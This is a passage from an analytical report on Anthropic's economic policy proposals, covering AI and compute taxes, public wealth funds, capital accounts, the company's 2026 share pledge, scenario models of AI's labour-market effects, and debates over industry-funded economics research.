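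They oppose taxes on computing hardware at this stage, comparing them to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Such taxes would discourage people from building the equipment that makes the economy richer, leaving less to share later.

The answer changes if AI systems start running companies and reinvesting nearly everything they earn in data centers and power plants. The systems would pay no wages and buy little that people consume, so taxes on labor and consumption would not reach most of the economy. The government would have to tax the systems' capital directly, including through taxes on computing power. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting such taxes as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Taking too much now leaves less to grow, but people benefit only if they eventually take some.

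In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. A 4% tax on $10 trillion of AI-owned capital would raise $400 billion a year. Capital growing by 10% a year before tax would still grow by about 6% after tax. They describe the scenario as hypothetical but not implausible.

Korinek was on Anthropic's council when these papers appeared, but according to the disclosure, Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations.

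#### Who would pay a token tax

Korinek and Lockwood class a token tax as a consumption tax, which implies that users bear most of it. But Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that taxes of this kind "would directly impact Anthropic's revenue and profitability". How the burden is split between users and AI companies depends on competition. If rivals have already pushed prices close to costs, the companies have no spare profit to absorb the tax, and users will pay nearly all of it. A company that can charge well above its costs may give up some profit to keep its customers. A token tax is therefore an unreliable way to make AI companies pay, and a tax on their economic rents would target them better.

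If the government taxes AI output at a fixed fee per thousand words and the price of that output halves, the fee doubles as a share of the price. Taxing revenue instead, an option Anthropic's framework mentions, would avoid this.

#### Whether it would slow useful adoption

Exempting businesses removes most of this worry, but it also exempts the use of AI that displaces workers. A furniture retailer that replaced its customer service staff with AI would pay no token tax, while a VAT would at least collect something when the retailer sold a sofa. Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning therefore seems to make a stronger case for a broad consumption tax that includes AI than for a special tax on AI. Their best argument for singling out AI is the practical one that, as labor matters less, governments might reasonably tax digital services more heavily than goods that people can easily sell on the black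 market. The exemption would also need enforcement, because a freelance designer may use one chatbot subscription for both client work and holiday planning.

Other supporters want to slow adoption. Anthropic's October 2025 policy list suggests that taxes on automation might offset the harm rapid automation does to displaced workers. Mittal and Manning would pay for a larger adjustment program by taxing the AI revenues of companies above a high market value. The more a tax slows automation, the less money it raises, so the two aims conflict. Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave the aim of slowing automation out of their analysis.

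Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the case for taxing computing power rests on "oversimplified and overconfident predictions" about decades of technological change. Korinek and Lockwood also oppose compute taxes now. Given the uncertainty, they advise governments to keep their tax systems flexible and avoid commitments they couldn't reverse.

#### Whether governments could collect it across borders

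Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that AI services cross borders easily, so they want the leading AI countries to coordinate their rules. A tax on final users is hard to avoid by moving abroad, because a company can move its servers much more easily than it can move its customers. Governments could also collect the tax through existing VAT and sales tax systems. Gamage's method of dividing profits by customer location is hard to avoid for the same reason. A compute tax is easier to avoid, because a developer can build its next data center in a country without one. Even a well-run token tax would miss people who download a free model and run it on their own computers, because there is no sale to tax.

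### Giving the public a stake

Several proposals would have governments invest in AI through funds they own, called sovereign wealth funds. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund built from AI companies' stock, Fortune reported. In the same week, President Trump said he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back" to the public, according to Euronews (2026).

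Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy suggested an AI Bond for Britain in a piece for the Centre for British Progress. The bond would invest in "the AI stack", roughly everything from chips to applications, and spread the returns across the country even if the research jobs stayed in a few cities such as London. If the most valuable AI companies turned out to be foreign, a fund that invested only in Britain would miss much of the gain.

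Korinek and Lockwood favor public ownership as insurance, and list it among the measures to take before labor loses its importance. The public's shares rise in value without any new tax if AI transforms the economy, and the fund still earns modest returns if AI stalls and workers keep their jobs.

How much the public gains depends largely on how the government gets the shares. If it buys them at the market price, the public comes out ahead only if AI does better than investors already expect. Donated shares, or shares that companies hand over as a tax, would shift wealth to the public immediately. Ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate the companies less strictly, since strict rules could cost the fund money.

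Marinescu's "digital dividends" would be funded by taxes on the digital sector and could grow with the need, but despite the name, recipients wouldn't own anything. That makes them quicker to start than an investment fund and easier for a later government to cancel.

#### Capital accounts

Anthropic prefers accounts that belong to individuals. The US government has begun to seed investment accounts for children at birth. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them, first to young adults entering the workforce and people in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money for retraining, relocation or a professional credential. Funding could include shares in AI companies.

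Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts are "slow-compounding" and cannot alone make up for permanent job losses that come soon. Suppose the government put $10,000 into an account for each of the 170 million people in the US labor force, at a cost of $1.7 trillion. At a 7% annual return, each account would hold about $12,300 after three years and $19,700 after ten. Either amount could pay for a course and a move to another city, but it wouldn't replace a salary for long. Workers who lost their jobs early would have the least, and anyone who withdrew money to retrain would give up the later growth on that money.

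Filling the accounts with AI shares might help, because the shares should do well if AI takes jobs. But they could also fall sharply in an ordinary recession, when people lose their jobs for other reasons and need the money.

A universal basic income would help sooner but cost far more. Paying the same 170 million people $10,000 a year would cost $1.7 trillion annually.

### What Anthropic supports

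Capital accounts are the only one of these measures that Anthropic backs now. It names the rest as candidates for a future in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks. The candidates for raising money are a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes, levies on AI use, and digital dividends. The candidates for distributing it are basic income, AI sovereign wealth funds, part-ownership for workers, and much larger capital accounts. "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario," the company wrote. It also said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but did not specify an amount.

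Amodei went a little further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that Anthropic released alongside the framework. Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor on a large scale, long-term income support for much of the workforce would "likely be necessary". The essay says that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income, but it does not define those companies or suggest a rate. It treats capital accounts as long-term support, whereas the framework argues for starting them before any disruption is visible.

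Amodei favors different taxes than the company's own economist does. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, supplemented by taxes on capital, until AI systems absorb much of the economy. A higher capital gains tax would more directly target the people who gain most from AI. But under US law investors generally owe it only when they sell, so it would collect little from founders who kept their shares.

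Tying new taxes to record unemployment also fits poorly with the argument for them, because the labor share can fall while nearly everyone still has a job if wages lag far behind profits. Anthropic doesn't say how far the labor share must fall before governments should act. US unemployment was 4.3% when the framework came out, so the company's support for any particular tax may be a long way off. Korinek and Lockwood would start before a crisis, by strengthening consumption taxes and learning to identify rents.

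### The October 2026 share pledge

Anthropic has since committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 18 October 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". It gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches than Anthropic's $200 million research fund.

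Eight days later, the company stated in its stock market filing that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares. The filing does not mention a stockholder vote, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Anthropic then went public at $83 a share, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). At that price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion, roughly 350 times the size of the research fund. Divided equally among the US labor force, that would be a single payment of about $410 per person.

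Among the public finance proposals, the pledge most resembles what Korinek and Lockwood call a windfall clause, a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional gains. The pledge's value rises with AI's success, as a sovereign wealth fund's would, but the fund is a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary, and no citizen has a claim on it. The fund could still put money or shares into individual accounts, which would come close to what Anthropic asks the government to do.

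Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what to pay out and to whom. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so people without a financial interest in the company have some influence. The fund's shares carry no general vote, although Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, an amended version of the filing, states that such shares generally convert to voting stock when an unaffiliated third party acquires them.

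Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). This fund will face that test when it starts paying out. Anthropic's accounts don't count the shares as outstanding while the subsidiary holds them, so other shareholders' reported stakes will shrink only once the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

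## How large the disruption will be, and whether company-funded research can tell

How much of this policy the US needs depends on how many people AI displaces and how quickly. There is little sign so far that AI has raised unemployment, but young people may be finding it harder to get hired. Anthropic's economists have measured the effect to date and modeled it up to 2030, and the company now plans to pay outsiders to test remedies.

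### What AI has done to jobs so far

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two Anthropic economists, published a study that ranked occupations by their "observed exposure" to AI. They started from a government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does outright get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

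Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. Actual use was far below what was technically possible. AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those who scored zero, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The method can detect a gap of roughly one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar version of the Great Recession, with unemployment in the exposed group doubling from 3% to 6%. It could easily miss a gap of less than a point.

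The results for people aged 22 to 25 were less reassuring. Their rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had already found a similar pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from the payroll company ADP. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6–16%, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. One study counts new jobs started each month and the other counts everyone employed, but they use separate data and both suggest that hiring of young people slowed. This supports Windfall Trust's argument that governments should watch hiring as well as unemployment. Neither result proves that AI was the cause. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that young people who weren't hired may have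 stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

McCrory's view had changed little by September 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson, he told the Harvard audience that AI so far seemed to complement skilled workers and that Claude had not automated every task in any occupation.

### A model of the economy in 2030

AI's weak effects so far could mean that its impact will stay small, or that a much larger change has just begun. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider both possibilities consistent with the data. Their model, from Anthropic's economics team, works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy in 2030.

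In the model, every job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version for the public, uses a nurse as an example. AI can't bathe a patient, so that task stays the same. It can help the nurse draft discharge instructions (augmentation), and it may record patients' vital signs by itself (automation). It may also create a new task, such as checking how well an AI system prioritizes incoming patients.

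Users of the public version choose how much AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it works alone, and how long displaced workers take to find a new occupation. The technical report also varies how many new tasks appear and the rate at which growing occupations advertise jobs.

In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it for 40% of the work in those tasks, so AI is involved in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all tasks. Each use cuts costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity. Labor earns 60% of national income, so the gain for the whole economy is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because automation also leads firms to invest in more computers and other capital.

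| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | More than double |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
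| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive workers are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of the workforce. When AI takes over some of their tasks, employers need fewer of them, and their wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. Those who lose their jobs look for work elsewhere, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so unemployment rises while they search.

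In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' lost income would take about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, and would still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

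#### How much depends on the assumptions

The scenarios are not forecasts, and the economists attach no probabilities to them. Some results also depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. The model can't show whether the average worker gains, because that depends on one of these numbers, how easily the economy can add capital. Under the standard assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. If capital is much harder to add, the average wage is 9.2% lower, and if capital is unlimited at the current rate of return, the wage is 30.1% higher.

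The outcome also depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' pay could fall freely, it would end up 42% lower than without AI, but overall unemployment would be only 3.1%. If their pay hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 15.2%.

This is a serious problem for Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, which uses unemployment as its main trigger. Office workers could lose two fifths of their expected pay without unemployment reaching even the lowest tier, at about 5%. In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises only from 3.8% to 4.6%, while the labor share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. The results of Anthropic's own model are therefore a strong reason to add triggers based on wages and the labor share.

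#### What the model leaves out

The main objection is that the model calculates output from what the economy can produce and leaves out whether people will have the money to buy it. An accountant who loses a job may stop eating out and put off replacing the roof. Restaurants and roofers then need fewer workers, even though displaced office workers are supposed to move into jobs like these. Wages in those jobs seem unlikely to be a third higher while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

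Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this feedback, in which layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs. It also omits recessions, financial crises and policy responses. Some omitted factors would lower unemployment, such as data center construction, which adds to demand, and larger government benefits, which could support spending. But if benefits don't increase, unemployment in the extreme scenario would probably be higher than the model estimates.

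The model's division of workers into two groups is also crude. Anthropic names nursing as an occupation displaced coders might move into, but the technical report puts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, in the cognitive group that AI displaces. The model also assumes that workers who switch groups immediately earn the new group's full wage, although displaced workers usually lose pay when they change occupations.

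Anthropic published several criticisms from outside economists that it has not resolved. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. More than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress by much more than the model allows. In the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, which the authors call a likely lower bound. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

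Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Data on AI use may well show this, but employment figures could look much the same in all three scenarios through 2027, because nearly all the divergence between them comes later.

Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. The survey is useful evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suited it.

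### What the council's members and other economists expect

Members of the Economic Advisory Council have different views on how far AI will go. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expected transformative AI to diminish the role of labor and bring unprecedented productivity gains. Korinek went further in slides published by the Bank of England, writing that advanced AI and robots would ultimately be able to perform any cognitive or physical task, "if we let them". The slides also list reasons why some human jobs might last longer, including slow adoption, legal restrictions and people's trust in other people.

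Fortune's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) reported that Cowen does not see mass unemployment as the main problem. Marinescu also thinks a massive net loss of jobs is unlikely. Their difference from Korinek may partly reflect different time horizons, because Korinek's slides describe an economy in which AI can already match people at everything.

Korinek and Cowen both signed "We Must Act Now", a statement that Korinek organized with Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Tom Cunningham of METR, an AI evaluation group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates (*We Must Act Now*, 2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026). By 15 July, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

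The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It mentions large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards as possibilities. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

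Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed the broad agreement to the vague wording, and the signatures support this. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, signed even though his published estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below the modest scenario. So the list shows that many economists take the possibility of a large disruption seriously, but not how many expect one.

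The sharpest disagreement was over steering AI. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and argued that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. The economist David Henderson wrote on Substack that "steer" sounded to him like government control and that he was disappointed Cowen had signed. Noah Smith declined to sign and, on the blog Noahpinion, compared the statement to the fallacy that because something must be done, any proposal will do. Acemoglu replied to such critics that companies are already steering AI toward displacing people from meaningful work.

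Cochrane's objection is strong against rules that restrict a technology before anyone knows its effects, but much weaker against preparations such as automatic benefit extensions, which cost little if the disruption never comes. The statement doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What the research fund will pay for

With its $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, Anthropic is trying to find out which preparations work. The fund will mostly support projects of $5 million to $30 million, which would allow for about 7 to 40 projects. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits experienced in large field experiments can apply from any country. An individual can lead a project but can't apply without an institution.

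Anthropic said it ended the small grants of $10,000 to $50,000 because it believes large projects will have more impact and because it had found many small grants hard to manage at once. It may still support small pilots through a partner that runs them. The change makes serious trials affordable, but a doctoral student with a good dataset can no longer apply alone.

The fund has five priorities:

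- **Workplaces:** experiments that randomly assign different AI systems to firms or teams, including systems designed with workers.
- **Career transitions:** retraining, job placement, licensing reform, and new ways for junior staff to gain experience if AI does the junior work.
- **Income support:** changes to unemployment insurance, and long trials of unconditional payments large enough to live on.
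- **Stakes in growth:** capital accounts, shares and dividends, as well as research on who would really pay the taxes that might fund them.
- **Public investment:** jobs in teaching, libraries, parks and community health, including guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed.

One suggested trial, a "fire drill" for retraining, would rapidly expand promising programs for job seekers across one state. Small programs often depend on excellent instructors and a few cooperative employers, and a sudden expansion would show whether they still worked without those advantages. If researchers expanded the programs in only some areas and compared all job seekers there with those in the other areas, the trial could also show whether graduates were merely taking jobs from other applicants.

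But the fire drill would take place while employers in the state were hiring normally, whereas a severe AI disruption would reduce the number of jobs available. Good results would show that a state can expand training quickly, but not that the training would help when far fewer employers were hiring. Anthropic has so far described the drill only as an example and has not named a state or a start date.

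Anthropic prefers grantees who will publish findings at key milestones, because final results might come too late. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but early results can mislead. People in a retraining course usually earn less at first because they are studying instead of working, so a good program may look like a failure after six months. But a trial that began in 2027 and followed earnings for two years would not have final results until 2029, well after the model's scenarios had started to diverge.

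### Whether Anthropic's funding compromises the research

In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, asks what harm the fund will do to the "funding-starved social sciences". Besides the risk that a company might tamper with results, a funder can influence a field just by deciding which questions get money, especially when other money is scarce.

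Anthropic's list of priorities partly supports this concern. Several of the projects would test policies from the company's own framework, such as retention tax credits and capital accounts. None of the listed projects would test a rule limiting how fast employers can replace workers with AI, although Anthropic says it would support such rules in a serious disruption. The list also doesn't include research on competition between AI companies or the prices they charge. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its priorities, but says it is more likely to fund those that fit them.

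Job prospects may influence researchers even more than grants do. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, argues that just knowing that technology companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Casper said that most people on one floor at MIT had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic", according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs, compared corporate AI research to working for Exxon.

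Korinek's career illustrates the concern. Hendrick reported in 2025 that Korinek wanted to inform decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating". That is a good reason to work inside an AI company, and Korinek can probably influence Anthropic more as an employee. But Korinek, previously an unpaid adviser, is now a staff member who leads work on the company's main economic model and helped organize the economics profession's best-known statement on AI.

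Anthropic's commercial interests could bias its research in either direction. Evidence that Claude helps workers would reassure customers and regulators. Evidence that AI will transform the economy could attract investors, though it could also frighten the public. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that the company plays down job losses, or that it exaggerates them.

The best reply to the critics is that outsiders can check much of the work. Anthropic promised regular public data releases when it launched the program, and it published the scenario model's equations and assumptions. Acemoglu, fellow MIT economist David Autor and council member Philipson commented on a draft of the model without having to endorse it. The March study took its employment figures from a public government survey, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with a different measure of exposure.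 Claude's usage data are harder to check, because outsiders see only what Anthropic releases.

The fund also leaves the trials to outside institutions, and Anthropic wants some of them to study taxes that would reduce its revenue. This counts in the fund's favor, although funding research on a tax costs Anthropic much less than the tax itself would. McCrory told the Harvard audience that economics could help the company understand the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions, but a team inside the company can't be the only judge of those trade-offs.

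Crockett (2026) argues in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that social scientists should require colleagues to be more open about conflicts of interest from industry funding, and should encourage research that doesn't depend on industry. Disclosure would help here, but the grant terms matter more. Korinek and Lockwood disclosed that Anthropic had no say over their tax paper. In the fund's research agenda, Anthropic doesn't promise grantees the same independence, or explain who will choose proposals or how it will handle conflicts of interest. Anthropic names no recipients on the fund's page, and no awards are known from other sources.
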